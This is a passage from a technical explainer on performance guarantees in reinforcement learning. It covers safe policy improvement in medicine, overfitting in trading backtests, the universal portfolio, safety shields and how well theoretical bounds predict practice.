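Some algorithms recommend a change only when the data support it strongly enough. Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh proposed one such method, *high-confidence policy improvement*, in 2015. It works as follows:

1. Divide the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose a candidate policy.
3. Use the second part to compute a lower bound on the candidate's value, usually by importance weighting.
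4. Return the candidate if the bound is above a required value, such as that of the current policy. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

If the bound is valid, the method returns a policy below the required value with probability at most δ. Unlike HOMER's theorem, this doesn't guarantee that the method will find a nearly optimal policy. The guarantee also doesn't depend on a correct model of the environment, because a poor candidate should fail the test in the third step.

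Long treatments make this test very hard to pass. In the earlier example, 1,000 patients had doctors who agreed with the new policy half of the time. Suppose the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death. With two decisions per patient, Hoeffding's inequality subtracts 0.15 from the estimated value at 95% confidence. With five, it subtracts 1.24, which is more than the highest possible value of 1. Reducing the subtraction to 0.05 with five decisions would take about 610,000 patients. Thomas and colleagues therefore developed tighter bounds and also used approximate ones, which need less data but may be wrong with probability greater than δ.

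The AI Clinician used an approximate bound of this kind, but it used the same bound to choose the best of 500 candidates. As with the configurations in the second section, the winner's high score may be partly or wholly due to luck. The second database provided a fresh test that addressed this problem, but it couldn't remove hidden confounding.

In 2019, Thomas and colleagues extended the idea in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. They called the resulting methods *Seldonian algorithms*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. The user defines a measure g of undesirable behaviour, with g above zero counting as unacceptable. The algorithm must then satisfy

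P[ g(returned policy) ≤ 0 ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where "No Solution Found" always counts as acceptable. This keeps the safety requirement separate from the reward, so a higher reward can't compensate for breaking it.

They tested the approach on insulin doses for a simulated adult with type 1 diabetes. Many patients calculate the dose for a meal with a formula:

dose = carbohydrates / CR + (blood glucose − target) / CF.

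CR and CF are personal settings used to calculate insulin doses, and a doctor normally adjusts them. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood glucose, so the Seldonian algorithm could change the settings only if there was enough evidence that the change would not make low blood glucose more common. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm sometimes returned settings that made it more common, even though its reward penalised low blood glucose. The Seldonian algorithm avoided this in the experiments, but it returned no solution when it had too little data.

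The past settings in this experiment came from a known random rule, so there was no hidden confounding and the importance weights were exact. Hospital records seldom meet either condition. The guarantee also assumes the patient's body will respond to insulin as it did before. In 2020, Yash Chandak and colleagues simulated diabetes patients whose responses changed over time. A method that assumed constant conditions returned unsafe policies more often than its stated limit. They proposed a version that forecasts a policy's future performance from its past trend, but it assumes the changes are smooth.

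### Learning during a digital-health trial

Some health decisions carry so little risk that an algorithm can learn from patients directly. A phone app can decide at random whether to send a reminder, and an unnecessary reminder does little harm. Because the app records the probability of each choice, researchers can later compute importance weights without having to estimate those probabilities.

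In REINFORCE, a randomised trial reported in 2024, Julie Lauffenburger and colleagues gave 60 people with diabetes electronic pill bottles and sent half of them text messages chosen by a learning algorithm. Medication adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher in the group that received messages (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). The control group received no messages, so the trial doesn't show that the algorithm did better than ordinary reminders would have.

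Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth, shows how researchers can limit what goes wrong while an algorithm learns. Anna Trella, Susan Murphy and colleagues ran its first trial in 2023 and 2024, in which the algorithm decided twice a day whether to send a prompt. They used a *contextual bandit*, which learns the immediate effect of each action in the current situation but does not plan ahead. Its linear model needs less data than a neural network, and researchers can check its updates more easily.

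A contextual bandit assumes that today's prompt does not affect how people respond later. This is doubtful, since people may start to ignore frequent prompts or delete the app. The researchers therefore reduced the reward when prompts were likely to become a burden. They also kept the probability of sending a prompt between 20% and 80%, so that the algorithm would keep trying both options and the data would be useful for later analysis.

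The team monitored the system during the trial and prepared fallbacks for technical failures. For example, the app received a schedule of prompts for future days, to follow if a participant didn't open it and it received no update. A software fault still caused the system to save data incorrectly for 7 of the 79 participants, and the researchers had to leave those participants out of their analysis.

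A toothbrushing app can easily fall back on an old schedule without much danger. In septic shock, an old schedule could be fatal, so the fallback has to be a doctor who is ready to take over.

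## Applying the checks in finance

Banks and trading firms use reinforcement learning mainly for four kinds of problem, all involving a series of decisions whose results become clear only later. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, names execution and portfolio rebalancing as typical cases.

| Task | What the agent chooses | What it is rewarded for |
|---|---|---|
| Order execution | How much of a large order to trade in each interval | A good average price compared with the price at the start |
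| Hedging | How much of an asset to hold against an option the bank has sold | Small swings in the combined value and low trading costs |
| Market making | The prices at which it offers to buy and to sell | The gap between the two prices, less any loss on the stock it holds |
| Portfolio choice | The share of its money in each asset | Growth in the value of the portfolio |

In finance, the environment is usually a *backtest*, a simulation that runs on one historical record of market data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (Gort, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical set-up. The agent observes its cash, its holdings, current prices and several market indicators, then buys or sells. The simulation updates the cash and holdings, looks up the next prices in the record, and rewards the agent with the change in the portfolio's value, minus a 0.3% fee on each trade.

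Replaying prices avoids one of the main difficulties with medical records. A price record shows roughly what any small trade would have earned, so the developer doesn't need importance weights. But this works only if the trades are too small to move the price. Even then, the developer has only one record to replay.

### One history is not many environments

A developer can run an agent a thousand times through the same ten years of market data. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such reruns measure the randomness of the agent, not of the market.

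Splitting the record into shorter periods helps only a little, because twenty years contain at most twenty separate one-year environments. Even if a strategy succeeded in every one, the zero-failure bound from the second section would still allow a failure rate as high as 13.9%. That bound also assumes that the years are independent draws from a distribution that will not change.

*AlphaZeroBeta* (2026) trains a portfolio agent on historical data and treats each asset as a distinct learning signal to increase the effective sample size. But correlated assets add less information than the same number of independent ones. If n assets have the same variance and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their average return has the same variance as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent assets. For 100 stocks with a correlation of 0.3, that is about three. AlphaZeroBeta aims for a market-neutral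 portfolio, which removes some of the shared movement, so its assets may provide more independent evidence than this.

### How selection inflates a backtest

The usual measure of a strategy is its *Sharpe ratio*, or return per unit of risk. It is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. A strategy that earns 5% a year more than government bonds, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Traders annualize a ratio for a shorter period by multiplying it by the square root of the number of such periods in a year.

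A backtest only estimates a strategy's true ratio. If the strategy has no skill and its true ratio is zero, the estimate from y years of data is roughly normal around zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√y. Using five-minute instead of daily returns does not reduce this error, because the data cover the same number of years.

Now suppose a developer tries N independent strategies without skill on one year of data and keeps the best. Let M be the highest of the N estimates. For any positive number t,

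e^(t·E[M]) ≤ E[e^(tM)] ≤ N·e^(t²/2).

The first step holds because the exponential function is convex. The second holds because e^(tM) is no larger than the sum of the N corresponding terms, each of which has an average of e^(t²/2). Taking logarithms and setting t = √(2 ln N) gives

E[M] ≤ √(2 ln N).

| Strategies tried | Upper bound, one year | Expected best, one year | Expected best, five years |
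|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.54 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.51 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.24 | 1.45 |

Ten worthless strategies and a year of data are therefore enough to produce a Sharpe ratio of about 1.5.

In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014), Bailey, Borwein and colleagues showed that searching through many trading rules can produce one that appears skilful by chance. They generated 1,000 random daily prices and searched for the best monthly trading rule, varying the entry day, the holding period, the loss at which to sell, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best of 8,800 combinations had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test that ignored the search put the probability of getting such a result without skill below 1%.

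Choosing strategies by their past performance can also lead to worse future results than choosing at random. Bailey and colleagues simulated strategies whose gains in one half of the record had to be offset by losses in the other, and the strategies that did best in the first half did worst in the second. Something similar may happen in real markets if prices tend to return to an earlier level.

They also worked out how long a backtest must be to keep the expected best ratio among N worthless strategies down to a chosen level S:

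minimum length in years ≈ (expected best in one year / S)² < 2 ln N / S².

With S = 1, five years of data allow at most 45 independent trials, and two years allow at most seven. These lengths of data are minimums, because a developer with exactly that much data should still expect the best of that many worthless strategies to score 1.

Gort and colleagues tried 50 settings for each learning algorithm on 87 days of data. The minimum backtest length for 50 independent trials is about five years. On 87 days of data, the best of 50 independent, worthless strategies would have an expected Sharpe ratio of about 4.6. Both figures overstate the problem if the settings produced similar agents, because similar trials count as fewer independent ones.

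### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for both selection and returns that don't follow a bell curve. The developer first computes SR₀, the Sharpe ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would be expected to reach:

SR₀ = (standard deviation of the ratios across trials) × (expected best of N standard normal draws).

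The deflated ratio then compares the observed ratio, SR, with this benchmark:

DSR = Φ[ (SR − SR₀)·√(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃·SR + (γ₄ − 1)·SR²/4) ].

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, T is the number of returns, and both Sharpe ratios are per period rather than per year. γ₃ is skewness, which is negative when large losses are more common than large gains. γ₄ is kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme returns are more common.

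The blog post *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) works through an example in which a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days, and its returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. The developer chose the strategy from 100 trials whose annual ratios had a variance of 0.5.

1. The benchmark is √0.5 × 2.53 = 1.79 a year.
2. Dividing by √252, the square root of the number of trading days in a year, gives SR = 0.157 and SR₀ = 0.113 per day.
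3. The numerator is (0.157 − 0.113) × √1,249, or about 1.58, and the denominator is 1.24.
4. The deflated ratio is Φ(1.28), or 0.90.

The strategy therefore misses the usual 95% standard, although its Sharpe ratio looks excellent. If the developer had disclosed only ten of the 100 trials, with the same variance, the result would have been 0.99. An investor who does not know the number of trials cannot make the correction.

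The 0.90 means that a strategy whose true ratio was only 1.79 would produce a lower backtest result than this one about 90% of the time. The post's interpretation of it as a 90% chance that the strategy makes money is a mistake. The chance that the strategy has skill also depends on how common skill is among the strategies people try. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026) list misreading p-values among five recurrent errors in the use of Sharpe ratios.

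### A test for overfitted agents

Gort and colleagues tried to detect overfitting before deployment. They trained agents on five-minute prices of ten cryptocurrencies from February to April 2022 and tested them in May and June, when the market crashed twice. Their method estimates how often the best setting in one part of the data does poorly in another:

1. Divide the training period into five blocks. Train on three and validate on the other two, for all ten ways of choosing them.
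2. Repeat this for 50 settings of the algorithm and record each setting's average validation returns over time.
3. Divide these returns into 14 time slices and consider every way of choosing seven.
4. Each time, find the setting that did best in the chosen seven slices and check its rank in the other seven.

The *probability of overfitting* is the share of cases in which the winner falls below the median. Gort and colleagues rejected agents with a probability of 10% or more. TD3 and SAC in the table are two other widely used learning algorithms.

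| Agent | Probability of overfitting | Decision | Return in the test period |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, with the validation method above | 8.0% | Accept | −35.0% |
| PPO, with ordinary five-fold validation | 7.9% | Accept | −55.5% |
| TD3 | 9.6% | Accept | −59.1% |
| PPO, with one validation period | 17.5% | Reject | −49.4% |
| SAC | 21.3% | Reject | −59.5% |
| Equal amounts of all ten currencies | Not applicable | Not applicable | −47.8% |

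Gort and colleagues conclude that less overfitted agents earn higher returns, but their evidence is weak. One accepted agent did much better than the rest, but the other two lost more than one of the rejected agents did. All these results also come from the same two months.

The agents had an unfair advantage over the equal-weight portfolio as well. They sold everything when an index of market volatility rose above about 90, and the researchers had chosen that threshold using the crash weeks in the test period. The backtest also ignored *slippage*, the difference between the price a trader expects and the price they get.

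The probability of overfitting depends only on how the settings rank against each other, so an agent can pass this check without making a profit if its setting is consistently the least bad.

### Longer records and live markets

Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, ran a broader test on American shares from 2004 to 2024. They selected shares from the historical membership of the S&P 500 index, including companies that later left the stock market. A backtest that uses only today's members would exclude many companies that failed. They chose shares in four ways and averaged each method's results over the individual shares and periods.

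| Sharpe ratio | Five random shares | Recent winners | Low-volatility shares | Chosen by an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| A2C | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| PPO | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| SAC | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

All three learning algorithms did worse than buying and holding the shares. ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method, did better than buying and holding in two of the four cases. The agents traded one share at a time and could not bet on falling prices, so these results do not cover every use of reinforcement learning in finance.

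Li and colleagues also tested trading agents built on large language models, including FinMem and FinAgent. FinMem's developers had reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 for Tesla shares over six months. When Li and colleagues reran FinMem over the same period with GPT-4o, the ratio was 0.40. Over the longer record, with shares chosen by rule, both agents did significantly worse than buy and hold. They took too little risk in rising markets and too much in falling ones. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

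A language model may also remember past prices from its training data, which would help it in a backtest but not in future trading. Xu and colleagues examined 18 studies of language-model trading and found none that fully documented this risk. None corrected for the number of strategies tried. Of the ten eligible studies with real prices and complete dates, eight had no continuous test of a year or longer. The 18 studies are not a representative sample of the field.

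In a live test, an agent can't have already seen the outcome, but live tests are usually short. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) notes that 21 language models traded live for 50 days in the benchmark LiveTradeBench. If all 21 had no skill and their results were independent, the best would still have an expected annualized Sharpe ratio above 4. Their results were probably correlated, which would lower this figure.

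*When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that language-model agents often beat buy and hold in live trading, though no agent or model was consistently best. On one share, the same agent design returned 3.79% with GPT-4.1 and −6.89% with Claude Sonnet 4. According to Xu and colleagues, the test covered two shares and two cryptocurrencies in August and September 2025, which is too little to separate skill from luck.

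A benchmark can use live prices without involving real trades. In *LiveMACE* (2026), agents trade with imaginary money, and their trades do not affect the market. LiveTradeBench leaves out fees and the gap between buying and selling prices. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of another trading agent whose Sharpe ratio fell from 0.43 to 0.22 once trading costs were included.

### Which assumptions fail in markets

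A guarantee for a trading agent typically needs some version of these four assumptions:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Stable dynamics | Interest rates and regulations change, and other traders may copy a profitable strategy until it stops working. |
| Prices unaffected by the agent's trades | A large order moves the price against the trader. |
| A state that contains what matters | The agent cannot see other traders' plans or the orders they have not yet placed. |
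| Bounded losses | With borrowed money or borrowed shares, a trader can lose more than the original stake. |

The execution model that Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss published in 2001 shows what the second assumption leaves out. In the model's simplest form, the price moves at random, and selling lowers the price the trader gets in proportion to the speed of selling. Selling X shares evenly over a time T then costs ηX²/T, where η measures how sensitive the price is to that speed. If selling a block over a whole day costs 0.2% of its value, selling it in a tenth of the day costs 2%.

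Selling slowly is cheaper but leaves the trader exposed to price changes for longer. Almgren and Chriss give a formula for the schedule that minimises expected cost plus a chosen multiple of the variance of that cost. The result is exact if η and the volatility are right and stay constant. But even the best schedule has a cost, and the price may still fall while the trader follows it.

In a simple price replay, η is zero, so an execution agent can learn to wait for what looks like the best moment and sell the whole block at once. In a real market, that could be the most expensive choice. *Agentic Trading* warns that policies can exploit such artefacts of a backtester and then fail badly on new data.

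The assumption of bounded losses can fail without leaving any sign in the data. Suppose a strategy earns 1% in 99 months out of 100 and loses 150% of the stake in the other. On average it loses 0.51% a month, but if the months are independent, about 70% of three-year records would contain no loss. The deflated Sharpe ratio could not correct for this in those records, because their returns would show no skewness.

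A developer could restore the assumption by setting a very wide bound, but the guarantee would then be of little use. If the developer rescales monthly returns between −150% and 1% to the range from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.05 permits a shortfall of about 7.5 percentage points a month.

### A guarantee that holds for any prices

Some algorithms for choosing a portfolio need no assumption about how prices move. The best known is the *universal portfolio*, which the information theorist Thomas Cover proposed in 1991. It competes with every *constant mix*, a strategy that rebalances to the same proportions each day. A constant mix can grow even when its assets don't. If one asset stays flat and another alternately doubles and halves, a half-and-half mix gains 50% one day and loses 25% the next, for a gain of 12.5% every two days.

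Cover's algorithm divides its money evenly among all possible mixes and leaves each share to grow, so its final wealth is the average over all mixes. For two assets, a short proof shows how far this can fall behind the best mix:

1. Let b be the proportion in the first asset. The wealth of a mix after T days is a product of T daily growth factors. Multiplied out, it is a sum of terms of the form c·bᵏ(1 − b)ᵀ⁻ᵏ, where c is never negative.
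2. Averaged over all b from 0 to 1, each term equals c/[(T + 1)·C(T, k)], where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of T.
3. C(T, k)·bᵏ(1 − b)ᵀ⁻ᵏ is a probability, so it is at most 1. The average of each term is therefore at least 1/(T + 1) of its value at any particular b.
4. Adding up the terms, the algorithm's wealth is at least 1/(T + 1) of the wealth of the best mix.

The best mix is the one that, in hindsight, would have ended with the most money. The algorithm's *regret* is the logarithm of that mix's final amount minus the logarithm of the algorithm's own, and over T days it is at most ln(T + 1). This bound divided by T shrinks towards zero as T grows, so in the long run the algorithm's growth rate is no worse than the best mix's.

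Over ten years, or 2,520 trading days, the algorithm is guaranteed to end up with at least 1/2,521 of the best mix's wealth. Cover and Erik Ordentlich later improved the factor to about 1/100 by dividing the money unevenly among the mixes. If the best mix turned a dollar into three, the improved theorem would guarantee only three cents. The algorithm would usually do much better, because mixes close to the best one earn almost as much.

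The algorithm can also match the best mix and still lose money. If both assets lose half their value at the same pace, so does every mix of them. The basic theorem leaves out trading fees, although Avrim Blum and Adam Kalai extended it to cover fees proportional to the amount traded. The basic theorem also takes prices as given, so it doesn't account for how a large investor's trades would have changed them.

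This guarantee addresses Misra's concern about new environments because it applies to any future market. However, it compares the algorithm only with fixed mixes, whereas HOMER's theorem compares HOMER with the best policy in a class. The guarantee is little help in diagnosing failures, because a loss can occur even when every assumption holds.

### Tracing a loss

Even a good strategy often loses money. If returns are normally distributed, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 earns less than the safe investment in about one year out of six. A strategy with a ratio of 0.5 does so in nearly one year out of three.

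Suppose a strategy stops working and its true ratio falls to zero. A developer compares its results since then with its old ratio, using a test that would wrongly reject a working strategy 5% of the time. The table shows how many years of daily returns the developer would need to detect the drop.

| Old Sharpe ratio | Years for a 50% chance of detection | Years for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.8 | 24.7 |
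| 1 | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The middle column agrees with the minimum track record lengths that *The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) calculates for showing that a strategy has any skill. These figures assume that the developer knows the old ratio and tests only once. Regular checks need a stricter threshold, as with the alarms in the fourth section. Occasional large losses also weaken the evidence. In an example from López de Prado, two years of monthly returns with a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 would give 98.2% confidence that the true ratio is positive if returns were normally distributed, but only 91.3% with the fund's actual pattern of losses.

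Comparing the real account with a replay of the same days can narrow the cause much sooner. If the replay makes a profit but the real account loses money, the developer should suspect fees, delays, market impact or a bug. Xu and colleagues recommend reconciling results before and after costs on a fixed record of trades, then rerunning the policy under conditions that change its later trades.

Execution costs are easier to monitor than returns because every order provides a new measurement. Suppose costs vary between orders with a standard deviation of 0.5% of order value, and the average cost rises by 0.02 percentage points. If the orders are independent, a developer needs about 3,900 for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% level. A desk that handles 200 orders a day would have enough in about four weeks.

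If the replay also loses money, the cause could be bad luck, a change in the market or an overfitted strategy, and it may take years to tell these apart from returns alone. Bailey and colleagues warn against assuming that other traders discovered a pattern and competed away the profit, because the pattern may never have existed. A complete log of the strategies tried before deployment helps the developer calculate the deflated Sharpe ratio. If that ratio was already low, the developer has good reason to suspect overfitting before blaming a change in the market.

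## Choosing between a provable method and a well-tested one

A guarantee can hold in every possible market and still be too weak to rely on, as with the universal portfolio. The developer from the first section, who needs a method for a thirteenth environment, also has options besides a theorem and a list of test scores.

| Option | Promise | Assumptions | Cost | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
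| Algorithm with a theorem | A nearly best policy in any environment that meets the conditions | The conditions hold, the code matches the proof and there are enough episodes | Trial and error in the new environment, often for more episodes than anyone can run | Low reward in several runs, with a list of suspects |
| Certificate for a trained policy | A minimum success rate in future environments | Test environments are random draws from the same source as future ones | Fresh environments, about 3,000 to certify a failure rate of 0.1% | More failures in use than the bound allows |
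| Wide testing alone | Nothing outside the tested environments | The new environment resembles the tested ones in whatever matters | Mainly computing time | Often without warning, and with no list of suspects |
| Unproven policy inside a verified safeguard | The agent stays out of certain dangerous situations | The model of the danger is right, the sensors work and a safe fallback exists | Building and checking the safeguard, plus lost performance whenever it steps in | Frequent interventions, or an accident if the model of the danger is wrong |

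A safeguard is a simple controller wrapped around a learned policy that engineers can't check directly; the controller is simple enough for them to check. Lui Sha described the general design in 2001, and in 2018 Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues published a version for reinforcement learning, which they called a shield.

Suppose a warehouse vehicle has a top speed of 2 metres per second and brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second every second. It needs at most 2 metres to stop. A safeguard measures the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead ten times a second and brakes if that distance is below 2.2 metres. The vehicle travels at most 0.2 metres between checks, so it has at least 2 metres left when it starts to brake. If it starts far enough away, it can't hit a stationary obstacle, whatever the learned policy does.

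This proof is short because it is about braking rather than learning. It also guarantees much less than HOMER's theorem, since a policy that just drove up to the same wall repeatedly would satisfy it. If a wet floor halves the braking deceleration, the vehicle will still be moving at about 1.4 metres per second when it reaches the obstacle. The design works only because standing still is safe in a warehouse, so it wouldn't work for an aircraft in flight.

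### The case against relying on proofs

Most developers use algorithms that have few useful guarantees. PPO and DQN explore largely by acting at random, which in the worst case takes a number of attempts exponential in the horizon. Theorists have mostly studied algorithms that deliberately seek out unfamiliar situations, and their proofs usually need simpler models than neural networks. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) treats the difference in exploration and the difference in models as two separate gaps between theory and practice.

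Gene Li's blog post *An Incomplete Theory for RL* calls RL theory "at odds with RL practice", mainly because so many of its results require completeness, a demanding condition on the model class.

Even when a useful theorem exists, its numbers may be far from those seen in practice. HOMER's proof requires more than 10¹⁶ episodes for a lock that HOMER solved in fewer than 10 million.

Mannor argues in *Why does reinforcement learning not work (for you)?* that when a project fails, people try one standard algorithm after another, which rarely works because most of the effort and ingenuity should go into defining the problem. This criticism applies to well-tested methods as much as to provable ones, since neither a good test record nor a theorem can help a developer who has written down the wrong reward.

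### How well bounds predict practice

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, compared theoretical bounds with the performance of PPO and DQN in 155 deterministic environments from common benchmarks: 67 Atari games, 55 Procgen levels and 33 grid worlds. They shortened some of these and then listed every state and transition, which let them compute the bounds exactly. When run for five million steps in each environment, PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

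The table compares several bounds with PPO's results. The first two columns of numbers cover only the environments that PPO solved.

| Predictor | Rank correlation with the steps PPO needed | Median factor by which it was off | Accuracy in predicting whether PPO would succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case for any algorithm | 0.24 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 63% |
| Bound for a strategic explorer | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
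| Time for random play to try everything | 0.35 | 6.3 × 10⁶ | 72% |
| How far ahead rewards matter | 0.69 | 1.1 × 10⁵ | 75% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |
| Steps that DQN needed | 0.77 | 2.3 | 85% |

Always predicting success would be right 61% of the time, so the worst-case bound is nearly useless for this purpose. The bound for a strategic explorer is much closer in size but ranks the environments badly, which isn't surprising, since PPO explores differently.

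The effective horizon came from the odd discovery that, in 104 of the 155 environments, an agent can act optimally by always taking the action that would lead to the most reward on average if it acted at random afterwards. PPO succeeded in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy):

1. Try every possible first action m times, acting at random for the rest of the episode.
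2. Keep the action with the highest average total reward.
3. Repeat for the next action, starting each episode with the actions already chosen.

In harder environments, GORP tries every sequence of k actions, rather than each action alone, before acting at random. With A actions and a horizon of H, it takes a total of H²·Aᵏ·m steps. The *effective horizon* is k + log_A m for the best choice of k and m, so the total equals H² times A to the power of the effective horizon.

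The ten-button lock shows when this number is large. In a version with a single good position at each stage, a wrong first button earns 0.1. The right first button, followed by random pressing, earns an average of 0.1 + 0.9/10ᴴ⁻¹ in a lock of H presses. With three presses that average is 0.109, and a few hundred attempts per button will usually reveal the difference. With 100 presses the difference is only 0.9 × 10⁻⁹⁹, so the effective horizon is about 100, the full length of the lock.

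Most of the benchmark environments are much easier than that. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. This gives a bound of about 180 million steps, compared with about 10²⁵ in the worst case. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

These results explain part of the dispute between theory and practice. PPO tends to work where the results of random play help identify the right action, as they do in many popular benchmarks. HOMER was built for environments where random play doesn't provide that information. PPO's success on benchmarks is therefore poor evidence that it will work on a task with a long effective horizon.

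The study has limits. The researchers tested the pattern on the same 155 environments where they had noticed it, and they chose the accuracy threshold that gave the best result. When they changed the rewards in the grid worlds to make learning easier, the effective horizon's predictions of the effect had a correlation of 0.48 for PPO but only 0.35 for DQN, where an older measure reached 0.70. Calculating the effective horizon requires a complete list of states and transitions, which nobody has for a new hospital. It also ignores generalization between similar situations.

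The later paper by Laidlaw and colleagues extended the idea to environments with randomness. They modified the same 155 environments to repeat the agent's previous action 25% of the time. In more than half, always choosing the action with the highest average return under random play still earned at least 95% of the best possible return. Their new algorithm, SQIRL, explores at random and uses a neural network to estimate those averages. It solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those where both failed. Unlike most proofs in this field, SQIRL's proof assumes only that the network predicts well on new data from the same source as its training data, which neural networks often do.

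### When the assumptions are only roughly true

Real problems rarely meet a theorem's conditions exactly, but a small enough violation does little harm. Suppose that at each step the real environment behaves differently from an ideal one with probability at most ξ, and that total reward lies between 0 and 1. Over N episodes of H steps, the two environments produce identical runs except with probability at most NHξ. The value of any policy differs between them by at most Hξ. A guarantee that holds in the ideal environment therefore becomes

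P[ V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ ε + 2Hξ ] ≥ 1 − δ − NHξ

in the real one. The 2 is there because the values of both the best policy and the learned policy may shift.

In HOMER's lock, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 makes one position look like another about once in a trillion observations. A run of 10 million episodes contains a billion observations, so with probability 99.9% none of them is ambiguous and the run goes exactly as it would if positions never looked alike. But over the 10¹⁶ episodes that the theorem requires, the agent would meet about a million ambiguous observations, so this argument would no longer provide a guarantee.

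Some proofs allow for errors in their assumptions. In 2020, Chi Jin and colleagues studied environments whose rewards and transitions are within ζ of being linear in d known features. If each episode has H steps, with a reward of up to 1 per step, the error lowers the average reward per episode by at most ζdH², up to constants and logarithms. With ten features, 100 steps and ζ = 0.0001, that is 10 out of a possible 100. The bound is proportional to ζ, but the multiplier dH² is 100,000 in this example.

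Performance doesn't always degrade so gently. Simon Du, Sham Kakade and colleagues showed in 2020 that even when features can represent the optimal Q-function with a small error, the agent may still need exponentially many episodes. Steier reports that existing guarantees for learning from fixed records assume the model class is exactly right, and that the effect of a wrong class is still poorly understood. A developer whose model class is wrong therefore has no formula for how much the error will reduce performance.

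### Flaws that analysis exposed

Benchmarks can miss flaws that a few lines of algebra reveal. Suppose a program uses a single number, w, to estimate values. It values one situation at w and the next at 2w. All rewards are zero, so the correct answer is w = 0. The program learns only from the step between the two situations, so it keeps moving w towards 0.99 × 2w, where 0.99 is the discount. If it moves a tenth of the way each time, every update multiplies w by

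1 + 0.1 × (1.98 − 1) = 1.098.

In a simplified version of an example that John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published in 1996, an initial error grows more than 11,000-fold after 100 updates. A similar learning rule had already produced a very strong backgammon program. That program learned from its own games and updated later positions as well as earlier ones, so its success did not reveal the problem.

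A more recent case is GRPO, a popular method for training language models to reason. In 2025, Zichen Liu and colleagues pointed out that GRPO divides the training signal for each answer by the answer's length. Each word in a 1,000-word wrong answer therefore receives a tenth of the penalty given to each word in a 100-word wrong answer, so training favours long wrong answers over short ones. Benchmark scores were rising at the time, and many researchers had taken the longer answers as a sign of better reasoning.

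Misra argues in *HOMER* that this kind of analysis is useful in practice because small counterexamples show the limits of earlier algorithms without expensive experiments in many environments. Levine and colleagues likewise read AC-State's proof and found that the algorithm fails in alternating mazes.

### Simulation and fundamentals

Langford's post *A Real World Reinforcement Learning Research Program* compares two ways of doing research, one based on tests and the other on proofs. Langford calls DeepMind and OpenAI's approach "empirical simulation". Its impressive demonstrations attract research funding, and newcomers can join easily because they have less to master. But researchers using a simulator don't care much how many attempts an algorithm needs, whereas an algorithm in a real application has to act reasonably from the start.

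Under the alternative, "real fundamentals", researchers first work out which kinds of problem are provably tractable. Contextual bandits, which the toothbrushing app used, are the simplest example. Researchers then build shared software for those problems and use it in applications. A developer whose task is one of these kinds gets a method that should work without special tricks.

Langford wrote the post to recruit researchers for Microsoft, and he gives no figures to support his claim that fundamentals create value far more efficiently. Later events partly support both sides. Contextual bandits run in real products, but developers of today's language models rely on policy-gradient methods, a family of algorithms that Langford criticised.

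*Pervasive Simulator Misuse with Reinforcement Learning*, a post on the same blog, points out another choice for a developer with a good simulator of the actual task. The developer can reset the simulator to the same situation repeatedly, so the program can try each action there and compare the results directly. Many people instead use algorithms designed for a world without resets and have to estimate the difference.

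### Language-model agents

Language models are currently the hardest case. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks. The model receives a prompt, writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gets a reward, such as 1 if a program confirms the answer is right. As with the long lock, there are far too many possible answers to search at random. Training works because the base model already gives good answers some of the time.

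Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, made this precise. They write π_base(y|x) for the probability that the base model gives answer y to prompt x, and π*(y|x) for the same probability under the best policy. The *coverage coefficient* is

C = the largest value of π*(y|x) / π_base(y|x).

It is roughly the number of answers that one must draw from the base model before a good one turns up by chance. They proved that an algorithm can get by with few scored answers even if C is large, but that it must generate at least

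min{ C, exp(R/β) }

answers, up to constants. R is the largest possible reward, and β sets a penalty for moving away from the base model. Their algorithm SpannerSampling needs few scored answers and runs in a time polynomial in C.

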